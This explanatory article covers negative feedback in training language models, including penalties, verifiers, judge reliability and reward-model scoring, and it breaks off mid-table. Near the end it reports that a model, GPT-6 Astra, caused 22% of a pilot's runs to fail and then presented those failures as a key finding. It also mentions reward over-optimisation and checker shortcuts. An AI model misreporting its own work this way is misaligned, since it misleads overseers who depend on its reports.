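# Using negative feedback to remove low-quality outputs when training generative models

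## What negative feedback is and the case for removing bad outputs first

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or code. Developers improve such a model by sampling its outputs, judging them, and adjusting the model accordingly. Positive feedback raises the probability of outputs judged good, and negative feedback lowers the probability of outputs judged bad. Many training methods use both in the same step, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

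Several researchers have argued that negative feedback deserves more weight than it usually gets. Together, their arguments suggest removing the clearly bad outputs first, and only then pushing the model towards excellent ones. The explanations below use language models, which produce text, because most of the relevant experiments do too.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each position the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

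p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible: Sydney with a logit of 2.5, Canberra with 2.0 and Melbourne with 0.5. Softmax gives Sydney 57%, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 8%. If a training update lowers Sydney's logit by 1 and leaves the other two alone, Sydney drops to 33%, Canberra rises to 55% and Melbourne rises to 12%. The update didn't directly reward Canberra or Melbourne, but both rose by the same factor because the probabilities must sum to one, even though Melbourne is also wrong. Real updates change the model's weights rather than single logits,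 so their side effects are messier, but the outputs' probabilities are always coupled.

### The usual stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example outputs, such as questions paired with good answers.

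Both stages train the model to imitate its data. *The Cringe Loss* (2023), which proposed a way to train on examples of what a model should not write, pointed out that standard training treats all its data as positive examples. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) observed in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that language models are usually trained on bad answers marked as bad only in the last stage.

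That last stage is often reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a reward model, which is trained to score outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. Its training data are usually preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better. Where a task has checkable answers, developers can instead use a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, for instance by running tests on code.

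The recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022 was supervised fine-tuning, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown more complicated. Lambert says that Xiaomi and NVIDIA now train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to learn all their skills.

A reward model is only a proxy, and a developer who trains too hard on it gets reward over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The common safeguard is to limit how far the model may drift from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the current training. KL divergence measures the drift. If P is the trained model's distribution over outputs and Q the reference model's, then

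KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. In the Australia example, the update that cut Sydney from 57% to 33% moved the model by about 0.12, using natural logarithms. Training then maximises the average reward minus a constant times the KL divergence, and a larger constant keeps the model closer to its starting point.

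Several experiments on negative feedback use a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so one update includes both positive and negative feedback.

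To compare methods, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, therefore use a standard estimator: draw a larger number n of answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

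1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over all problems is pass@k. For a problem with ten samples and two correct answers, the formula gives 20% at k = 1 and 78% at k = 5. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model is right on a single attempt, while pass@k at large k shows how many problems it can solve at all given enough tries. A training method can raise one and lower the other.

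### Four ways to deal with a bad answer

Discussions of "removing bad outputs" often conflate four different operations. In an unrealistically simple example, a model has only four possible answers to the prompt "Why are summers warm and winters cold?" The probabilities are invented.

| Quality | Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. | 40% |
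| Sloppy | It's the tilt, basically the sun hits different and things heat up. | 30% |
| Competent | The Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year and gets more direct light then. | 25% |
| Excellent | The Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun gets steeper light and longer days, which is why Australia has summer in December. If distance were the cause, both hemispheres would have summer at once. | 5% |

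**Filtering** means leaving bad examples out of the training data. For example, a developer samples four answers, throws away the wrong one and fine-tunes the model on the other three. The wrong answer plays no part in the update, so its probability falls only as a side effect of the others becoming more likely, and that effect can be small. When Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on correct answers to grade-school science questions, the correct answers became more likely, but plausible wrong answers did not become much less likely.

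Lambert describes rejection sampling, a widely used form of filtering in which a reward model scores perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and the developer fine-tunes the generative model on the highest-scoring ones. Despite its name, rejection sampling involves no negative feedback, because the developer leaves the low-scoring answers out of training.

**Penalising** puts the wrong answer into the update with a minus sign, which is negative feedback as defined above. If only rejected answers change the model, it is negative-only training. Suppose the penalty halves the wrong answer's probability from 40% to 20%, and the other answers gain the freed probability in proportion to what they had. The sloppy answer goes from 30% to 40%, the competent one from 25% to 33% and the excellent one from 5% to 7%. The model now gives a true answer 80% of the time instead of 60%, but its most likely answer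 is the sloppy one.

GRPO would mix this penalty with rewards. Suppose the group contains each of the four answers once, and a checker gives one point to any answer that names the tilt and none to the rest. The wrong answer scores −1.73 and the other three score +0.58 each, so GRPO reinforces the sloppy answer as much as the excellent one.

**Preferring** one output over another trains on a pair, and the update widens the gap between the two. Neither output has to be good or bad. An annotator who compares a competent answer with an excellent one will label the competent one "rejected" although nothing is wrong with it, and an annotator who compares a wrong answer with a sloppy one will label the sloppy one "chosen". Widening the gap also does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. Lambert notes that methods that train directly on pairs often lower the probability of both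 answers, but lower the rejected one's further.

**Blocking** filters answers when the model is used and leaves the model unchanged. A checker screens each answer before the user sees it. If the answer is the wrong one, the checker discards it and the model generates another. Users then see the sloppy answer half the time, the competent one 42% of the time and the excellent one 8% of the time. The model still produces the wrong answer 40% of the time, so users will see it again if someone switches the checker off. Best-of-N sampling also happens when the model is used. The system generates N answers, scores them and shows only the one with the highest score.

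The proposal to remove bad outputs first concerns penalties, so evidence about filtering, preference pairs or blocking bears on it only indirectly. Descriptions of all four methods use the word "rejected", so the word doesn't reliably show which one an experiment used.

### The argument in four premises

No single author makes the whole argument for removing bad outputs first. The version here is reconstructed from several authors, some of whom take the argument further than others.

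1. Judges, whether people or models, reject bad work more reliably than they rank good work.
2. Lowering the probability of bad outputs leaves better ones in their place.
3. Doing this first is safer or more productive than pushing towards the best outputs.
4. The same holds where quality is subjective.

If all four are true, a developer should first penalise clearly bad outputs and try to produce excellent ones later, for both essays and equations.

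*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, gives one of two versions of the claim about judges. It contrasts the question "which is better?" with the question "what is wrong?". A judge deciding which of two answers is better has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else against one another for a particular reader, but can often show what is wrong with an answer by pointing to one false statement. In the example about the seasons, anyone who knows the astronomy can reject the wrong answer, but whether the excellent answer is better than the competent one depends on whether the reader wanted a sentence or a paragraph.

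Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, compare rejecting outputs with accepting them, rather than with ranking them. A failed test exposes a concrete bug in a program, but a program that passes every available test may still contain one. A checker of this kind is a one-sided verifier, meaning that only its rejections can be trusted.

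Reliably rejecting bad outputs is of little use if equally bad ones replace them, so the argument also depends on what the replacements are. According to Zhu and colleagues, penalising a wrong answer in mathematics shifts probability towards other candidates that were already plausible under the model. The benefit therefore depends on what the model had already learned. In the Australia example, the penalty on Sydney helped because Canberra already had a probability of 35% and Melbourne only 8%. If those two figures had been swapped, the same penalty would have moved most of the freed probability to Melbourne, which is also wrong.

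The safety argument for removing bad outputs first starts from the risk of rewarding the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues argue that when a checker is incomplete, rewarding whatever passes it can reinforce shortcuts that satisfy the check without solving the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) raises a similar worry about prose: if an AI judge scores AI-written text above expert human writing, training a model to score well with that judge will produce more slop, meaning text marked by the overused phrases, patterns and emptiness associated with AI writing.

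The argument that negative feedback is productive rests on how much a model can learn from each example. Hamdan and Yuret trained one copy of a model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then picked the option that the first copy rated likely and the second unlikely. Going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers added nearly 15 percentage points of accuracy, whereas each doubling of the correct answers used in ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point on average. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions, because the paired models cannot easily generate text.

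A developer could accept both lines of reasoning and still apply penalties and rewards at the same time, so the claim that bad outputs should be removed first goes beyond them. Cheng suggests a division of labour rather than an order, with prohibitions covering safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preference learning covering the rest.

The premise about subjective quality extends the argument to tasks with no answer key. Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Nobody can look up the answer as they could the name of a president. The premise holds only if readers who disagree about which poem is better still agree on which poems are bad, and if penalising the bad ones leaves better poems. Cheng does not claim this, and allows that it may not be possible to describe helpfulness,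 creativity and appropriate tone in terms of what to avoid.

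## Why rejecting may be easier than approving, and how well people do it

The case for removing bad outputs first depends on the assumption that judges reject bad work more reliably than they rank good work. Some of the support for this assumption is logical and would apply to any judge. The rest comes from studies of how people judge, mostly in settings unrelated to generative models, such as conference peer review and logic tests.

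### One failed condition is enough to reject

A necessary condition is one that a piece of work has to meet to be acceptable at all. A program, for example, might have to run, return the right result and finish in time. If C₁ to Cₙ are all the conditions that matter, then

acceptable = C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

unacceptable = (not C₁) or (not C₂) or … or (not Cₙ)

A judge can reject a program as soon as it crashes, but has to check every condition before approving one. If a program has to meet ten conditions and fails one at random, a judge who checks them one by one and stops at the failure needs 5.5 checks on average, compared with ten for an approval.

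Approving is easier than rejecting when one good part is enough. A list of twenty research ideas is worth having if one of them is excellent, so a reader can approve the list on reaching that idea but can reject it only after reading all twenty. In many judgements about writing, no single part decides the outcome, because strengths can make up for faults. A very funny essay can be good despite a clumsy paragraph, so finding that paragraph isn't enough to reject the essay.

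Even where the logic applies, it shows only that rejecting takes less work. Rejections can still be wrong, because a judge can see faults that aren't there. Suppose half of a model's outputs meet all ten conditions and the other half fail exactly one. A judge who gets each check wrong 5% of the time rejects 97% of the faulty outputs. But ten checks give ten chances of a false alarm, so the same judge rejects 40% of the flawless ones. The table compares this judge with one who never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of real faults.

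| Judge | Rejections that are mistaken | Approvals that are mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong on 5% of checks, in both directions | 29% | 5% |
| No false alarms, misses 30% of faults | 0% | 23% |

The judge with no false alarms is a one-sided verifier, like a set of tests that fails only programs with real bugs. A picky editor working through a long style guide is closer to the judge who errs in both directions, whose approvals are more reliable than their rejections. The premise therefore depends on judges rarely objecting to good work, as well as on the logic of necessary conditions.

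### Cheng's argument for prohibitions

Cheng bases a general argument about training on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases proves it. Cheng borrows the phrase *via negativa* from the writer Nassim Taleb, who used it for the idea that removing what is harmful is more robust than adding what seems beneficial.

According to Cheng, preferences depend on context and are coupled, meaning that the ideal value of one quality depends on the others. For example, how much detail an answer should contain depends on how much the reader already knows, which also affects what counts as concise. An annotator who picks the better of two answers has to reduce all of this to a single choice. Cheng argues that this choice often captures only a surface feature, such as agreement with the user, and that training on preferences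 therefore tends to produce sycophantic models, which tell users what they want to hear.

Cheng describes faults, by contrast, as discrete, independent of one another, checkable and stable. For example, the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is false no matter who is asking or how long the answer is. A developer could therefore, in principle, list all the prohibitions. Each one removes some outputs, and Cheng argues that after enough of them, "any response within the feasible space is approximately acceptable".

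Cheng supports these claims only by reinterpreting other people's results, so the premises have to stand up by themselves.

The claim about preferences seems broadly right when both answers are competent. It is weaker when the answers differ greatly in quality, since almost any reader in almost any context would prefer correct directions to wrong ones.

The claim that faults are stable works for plain factual errors but much less well for other faults, which depend more on context. A joke is a fault in a condolence letter but not in a comedy sketch. Leaving out the units is harmless in a chat about the weather but could kill someone in a dosing instruction. A finite list of rules can also require unlimited checking. For example, applying the single rule "Do not fabricate citations", one of Cheng's examples, means looking up every citation.

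The narrowing claim is partly just set theory. If Aᵢ is the set of outputs that prohibition i allows, then the outputs that survive n prohibitions are

Fₙ = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

and another prohibition can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Cheng calls prohibitions non-conflicting for this reason: a new one never readmits an output that an old one excluded. They can still conflict in the ordinary sense that no useful output satisfies all of them. "Don't leave out any known risk" and "don't bury the serious risks in a long list" are both sensible rules for describing a medicine. If the medicine has eighty known side effects, it's hard to obey both.

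Prohibitions can also shrink the set of allowed outputs without improving it. Of the four answers about why summers are warm, prohibiting false statements removes the wrong one, and prohibiting vague wording removes the sloppy one. Prohibiting anything over two sentences then removes the excellent one. "The seasons have an astronomical cause" passes all three prohibitions, and so does a refusal to answer. The developer could add "do not leave the question unexplained", but that is a demand for a good explanation phrased as a prohibition. Cheng's convergence claim holds only if the prohibitions remove bad outputs faster than good ones, and they don't necessarily do so.

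Two of the methods that Cheng cites as evidence also use positive signals. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single outputs that annotators have labelled desirable or undesirable. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the improved answers. The success of either method is therefore weak evidence that prohibitions work on their own.

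Cheng's testable prediction is that more capable models have mostly learned what to leave out and so give shorter, denser answers. Cheng says informal comparisons within Anthropic's Claude family support this. But a model could also learn to be concise because annotators preferred concise answers, so even a clear result would not show that prohibitions made the answers shorter.

### There may be more ways to be bad than to be good

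Psychological research raises a different problem for the idea of a finite list of faults. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017), in *Why good is more alike than bad*, argue that positive things resemble each other more than negative things do, because good qualities are usually moderate. Koch gives the example of room temperature in Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds*. People are comfortable between roughly 18 and 30°C, while an uncomfortable room can be too cold or too hot.

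Each such quality has one good range with a bad range on either side. Three qualities therefore give 27 combinations of ranges, and 26 of them contain at least one fault. Work that has to meet every condition can fail in many more ways than it can succeed, so a single failure is easy to find, but the full list of failures is long.

In *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016) asked participants to arrange words on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Participants placed positive words closer to each other than negative ones. The same pattern appeared for experiences from participants' own lives, and in existing ratings of about 14,000 words and 1,000 pictures. People might only perceive good things as more alike, so the researchers also used a measure that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. They counted how often pairs from 40 of the words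 appeared together on websites and in passages from 738 books. The positive words again clustered more tightly, as Alves (2016) reports in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*.

For many qualities of a text, then, a description of the target may be shorter than a list of the faults. "About 200 words" covers both "not too long" and "not too short". The limits also vary by reader, since a paragraph that is too long for one person is too short for another. Faults of this kind depend on context, as Cheng says preferences do.

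Alves allows for exceptions, such as the concentration of poison in the blood, where less is always better. Factual errors look like another exception, because readers always want fewer of them. Cheng's argument is therefore strongest for accuracy and weakest for length, tone and level of detail.

None of these studies compared good and bad drafts of the same piece of work, and one model's faults may be much less varied than bad things in general. People recognise slop because the same phrases keep turning up. A developer fixing one model needs a list of that model's faults, which could be fairly short.

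### Speed of judgement

"People are better at rejecting than approving" could mean that they reject faster, that they agree more about what to reject, or that they are more often right when they reject. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Of the possible advantages of rejecting over approving, speed has the least support. In experiments that Alves describes, participants classified positive words as positive faster than they classified negative words as negative. The proposed explanation is again similarity, because a word that resembles many others of its kind is easier to classify. But participants were better at telling whether they had seen a word before if the word was negative. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes a similar split across the wider literature, in which people detect negative stimuli more readily and tell them apart more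 accurately but classify positive stimuli faster.

These experiments used single words and other simple stimuli. Someone reviewing a long program can stop at the first serious bug, so rejecting it may well take less time overall than approving it, even if each judgement is no faster.

### Agreement between judges

The best data on agreement come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43. It also reports that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers.

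| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same figure if the verdicts were random | 74% | 77% |
| One committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 18% | 15% |
| The same figure if the verdicts were random | 26% | 23% |

About half of acceptances would have flipped, but fewer than a fifth of rejections, mostly because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that drew lots would also agree on most of their rejections. Compared with drawing lots, the real committees reduced disagreement by about a third, equally for acceptances and rejections.

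Every disagreement consists of one acceptance and one rejection, so if two committees accept the same number of papers, their agreement on rejections must beat chance by the same proportion as their agreement on acceptances. An experiment with only two verdicts therefore can't show that people agree more about bad work, however large it is. Testing that would require a finer scale. For instance, researchers could measure how often one committee accepts a paper that the other placed in its bottom tenth. The rejected papers at NeurIPS included many near misses, but the proposal to start by removing bad outputs concerns only clear failures.

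The 2021 committees also disagreed about whether particular flaws were fatal. Reviewers can agree that a paper has a weakness and still disagree about whether to reject it, which fits poorly with the idea that faults are discrete and either apply or don't.

### Whether the rejections are right

Judges can agree and all be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires an outside standard. Cortes and Lawrence used citations. Among 414 accepted papers from 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.051). They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the 2014 review process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

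This is the most direct human evidence for the premise, but it's weaker than the conclusion suggests. The correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers means that scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in their citations. Part of the gap between the two groups arises because accepted papers all have high scores, and this narrower range weakens the correlation with citations. If scores follow a bell curve and relate to citations equally strongly at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected three-quarters would shrink to about 0.15 among the accepted quarter. The remaining drop, from 0.15 to 0.05, is suggestive but could be due to chance.

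Citations are an imperfect standard too. They partly reflect topic and publicity, and authors may have improved their rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere. Including the 584 papers that Cortes and Lawrence didn't trace could have moved the correlation in either direction.

The psychologist David Dunning has studied the same question using tests with known answers. In the SmartPlanet interview *Q&A*, he describes giving participants a logical reasoning test and then showing them other students' completed tests, which ranged from terrible to perfect. The participants estimated each student's score. They were close for a student who got 4 out of 20, but guessed only 12 or 13 for a student who got all 20. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates didn't help. Dunning says everybody can agree on who the poor performers are, but not on who the top performers are.

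This result supports the premise less strongly than it first appears to if the mechanism Dunning proposes is right. He suggests that people mark an answer wrong when it differs from their own. A judge who would get 12 or 13 of the 20 questions right would then give a perfect paper 12 or 13, rejecting seven or eight correct answers. With a weak paper, the judge would still reject some correct answers but would also credit wrong answers that match their own. These errors partly cancel, so the total is about right even though many individual marks are mistaken.

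In training, each judgement matters because penalties apply to individual outputs. Judges who can't understand some correct answers could still reliably identify a model whose answers are mostly bad, but if they penalised single answers, they would penalise those correct ones too. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily fix this. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns that the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead where too few people identify the best available idea. In such cases, a majority vote to reject would remove that idea.

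Dunning's example from the arts is the film *Vertigo*, which got very mixed reviews on release but topped a British Film Institute poll about fifty years later. One film proves little, but it illustrates the risk, particularly with subjective work, that people will mistake good work for bad because it is unfamiliar.

Judges with little skill also miss real faults. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound. They and an instructor then watched a video of the work. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors with gloves, but 24% of those with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. They seem to have learned the rules for gloves but not yet the others, since going easy on themselves wouldn't explain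 such uneven results.

Dunning's general explanation is that judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing one. For example, someone who can't write a grammatical sentence will struggle to spot grammatical errors. He and Justin Kruger made this argument in 1999 to explain why the people with the lowest test scores overestimate their performance the most, a finding that became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In a later study of 141 students who had just taken an exam, the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves near the 60th.

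Statisticians have objected that this pattern can arise even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging themselves. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, according to Scientific American, the bottom quarter got 10 out of 20 right and the top quarter got 17, and both groups guessed about 14. If everyone guesses 14 regardless of skill, low scorers will overestimate and high scorers will underestimate. Luck adds to the effect, because the bottom quarter includes people who did worse than usual but guessed their usual score. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) add, in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, that a person near the bottom of the scale has little room to guess too low. *Skill and self-knowledge*, another 2022 paper, tested Kruger and Dunning's explanation and found that differences in people's ability to judge their own performance contributed a negligible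 amount to the pattern. A 2024 paper, *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, reports that result for creative work, where quality is harder to score.

Dunning replied briefly in a 2025 talk, published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), that other researchers have examined the effect using established methods for correcting the statistical problem. He also cited a recent study of chess players, who on average believed their official ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points.

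This dispute is about whether unskilled people know they are unskilled. It matters less for negative feedback than it may seem to, because a developer who collects rejections needs to know whether judges catch errors in a model's work. The nursing students missed about half of the errors their instructors saw, and that is true whatever they believed about their own competence.

In his talk, Dunning also described an experiment in which his team showed one group a set of scientific claims, such as "alcohol has more calories than fat", and another group the same claims reversed. If people had no bias, the shares who judged the two versions true would average 50%. The average was usually well above that, so people lean towards accepting what they read. In a related experiment, participants who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was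 in rejecting false ones.

Experts may therefore be able to reject answers accurately when most other people can't, even on simple facts. Dunning's team asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. Only 15% correctly chose winter and most chose summer, but respondents were about 80% sure of their answers. Many of these people would presumably approve the wrong answer about the seasons, and some might reject the excellent one because it denies that distance is the cause.

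## Whether models recognise bad outputs better than good ones

A training run can need millions of quality judgments, far more than experts could make, so developers use programs and other models to make most of them. A program or model may be right almost every time it rejects an output and still accept most bad outputs.

### Error rates of one-sided verifiers

Xu and colleagues describe a one-sided verifier with three probabilities:

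- P(wrong | rejected), the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong
- P(wrong | accepted), the share of accepted answers that are nevertheless wrong
- P(rejected | wrong), the share of wrong answers that the verifier catches

With a one-sided verifier, nearly all rejected answers are wrong, but so are a good many of the accepted ones.

Xu and colleagues measured these rates on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small language models from Alibaba. For programming problems, the verifier was a few public unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the expected output. For logic puzzles about which features belong to which house, a program checked that the answer had the right format and used only permitted values, but did not check it against the clues. For olympiad mathematics, the model checked its own solutions. The table gives the figures for Qwen3-4B.

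| Task | Verifier | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TACO (programming) | Unit tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Unit tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Unit tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
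| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The 100% figures follow from how the experiment defined a correct answer. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, which included the public ones, so failing a public test made it wrong by definition. Similarly, a puzzle answer with a missing house can't match the solution. These figures illustrate that an answer is wrong if it fails a necessary condition, but only the mathematics row measures how well a model judges. If a public test expected the wrong result, it would reject correct programs, and the measurement wouldn't reveal this because the full set contains the same faulty test.

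How likely an accepted output is to be correct depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the verifier. The unit tests caught about nine in ten wrong programs on both TACO and CodeContests, yet accepted programs were wrong three times as often on TACO. Together, the rates imply that about 94% of the model's TACO programs were wrong, against 75% on CodeContests. Out of 1,000 TACO programs, about 113 wrong ones would pass the tests, outnumbering the 62 correct ones.

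### A model checking its own mathematics

The same arithmetic shows what Qwen3-4B did with its own mathematics. Out of 1,000 solutions, the rates imply roughly these numbers:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 62 | 3 | 65 |
| Accepted | 433 | 502 | 935 |
| Total | 495 | 505 | 1,000 |

A rejection is much stronger evidence than an acceptance. It raises the chance that a solution is wrong from about 50% to 96%, while an acceptance raises the chance that a solution is correct only from 50.5% to 53.7%.

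Nearly all of the 65 solutions that Qwen3-4B rejected were wrong, but it failed to reject seven in eight wrong solutions. A developer who penalised only the rejected solutions would therefore rarely penalise a correct one, but would leave most of the wrong ones unpenalised. The larger Qwen3-8B was right in 97.4% of its rejections but caught only 8.8% of its wrong solutions.

The checker's instructions probably explain part of this pattern. Xu and colleagues presented the solution to the model as its own earlier reply and asked it for specific errors that would change the final answer. They told it to overlook missing rigour and to approve the solution whenever a suspected error was ambiguous. They wrote the prompt this way so that the model would look for errors rather than certify solutions.

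The mathematics result shows that a small model can apply a cautious standard for rejection. But any judge who rejects only when sure will reject seldom and usually be right. Likewise, a model told to approve only solutions it had confirmed line by line might approve few and be right about most. An experiment would have to compare both instructions to show that the model finds errors more easily than it confirms correct work.

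### Judges that approve too much

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with models recognising good work and missing bad work. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call this agreeableness bias in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 language models comment on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling comments from some of the models as valid or invalid, and all 14 models then acted as judges.

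Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Each invalid comment either made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that didn't exist in the student's program.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy looked good. But a judge that approves 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones would reject 37 valid and 19 invalid comments out of every 1,000, so about two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes.

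This result differs from the mathematics one, where 96% of rejections were right, mainly because the share of bad outputs was different. Both kinds of judge approve nearly all good work and miss most bad work. The next table applies each judge's error rates to both situations, assuming that the rates don't change with the share of bad outputs.

| Judge | Correct rejections if 50% of outputs are bad | Correct rejections if 7.5% are bad |
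| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B on its own mathematics | 96% | 65% |
| A judge of student comments (96% and 25%) | 86% | 34% |

Qwen3-4B would still do better, since it wrongly rejected only about one correct solution in 190. But its 96% alone isn't enough to tell how trustworthy its rejections would be on another task, or on the same task with a better model.

A stricter judge doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. With 7.5% of comments invalid, about a fifth of its rejections would be right. It and GPT-4.1 were among the newest judges in the study, so current models may do better. *Judging the Judges* (2024) had already found leniency in Llama2-70B, estimating that it marked answers as correct 99% of the time when it wasn't tracking the right verdict, though another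 judge, JudgeLM-7B, leaned towards marking them incorrect.

Combining several judges helps a little. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid comments. When they instead rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, they caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. Adding judges can't help much because they tend to miss the same faults. All 14 missed about a quarter of the invalid comments, but would have all missed only 4% if each judge had missed 80% independently.

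Jain and colleagues got much better results on an easier question, namely what share of a model's comments is valid. If g is that share, a judge should approve a proportion

g × P(approved | valid) + (1 − g) × P(approved | invalid)

of all comments. With some human labels to estimate the judges' error rates, a developer can work backwards from the approvals to g. Using labelled comments from five models, the method estimated the share for a sixth to within 1.2 percentage points. That is useful for deciding which model to buy, but it doesn't identify the individual comments to penalise.

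### Models judging their own work

A model that judges its own output may also be biased towards that output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls this self-enhancement bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability didn't reduce the bias and could make it worse.

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own employees do. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of those employees.

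*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests in which GPT-6 Astra overlooked a serious fault in its own work. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

Self-enhancement bias is compatible with the premise that models reject more reliably than they rank, because preferring one's own output to someone else's is a mistake in ranking. The size of the bias seems to vary by task, and *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. The token budget is a bigger problem for the premise, because a judge should be able to reject a fault as plain as a failed setup.

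A developer could avoid direct self-preference by using a different model as the judge. But the judges of student comments missed most of the faults even though they were mostly assessing other models' work.

### How reward models score equally good answers

The premise compares rejecting bad work with ranking good work, and the best evidence about ranking comes from reward models. A reward model nearly always scores one answer above another, even when neither is better. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity and measure two abilities separately. If r(a) is the score of answer a, and ε is a tolerance below which a difference in score counts as a tie, then

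discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

Their example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament has several events, so there are many correct answers, and none is better than another. These are the scores that a leading reward model, Skywork V1, gave to seven answers:

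| Answer | Correct? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
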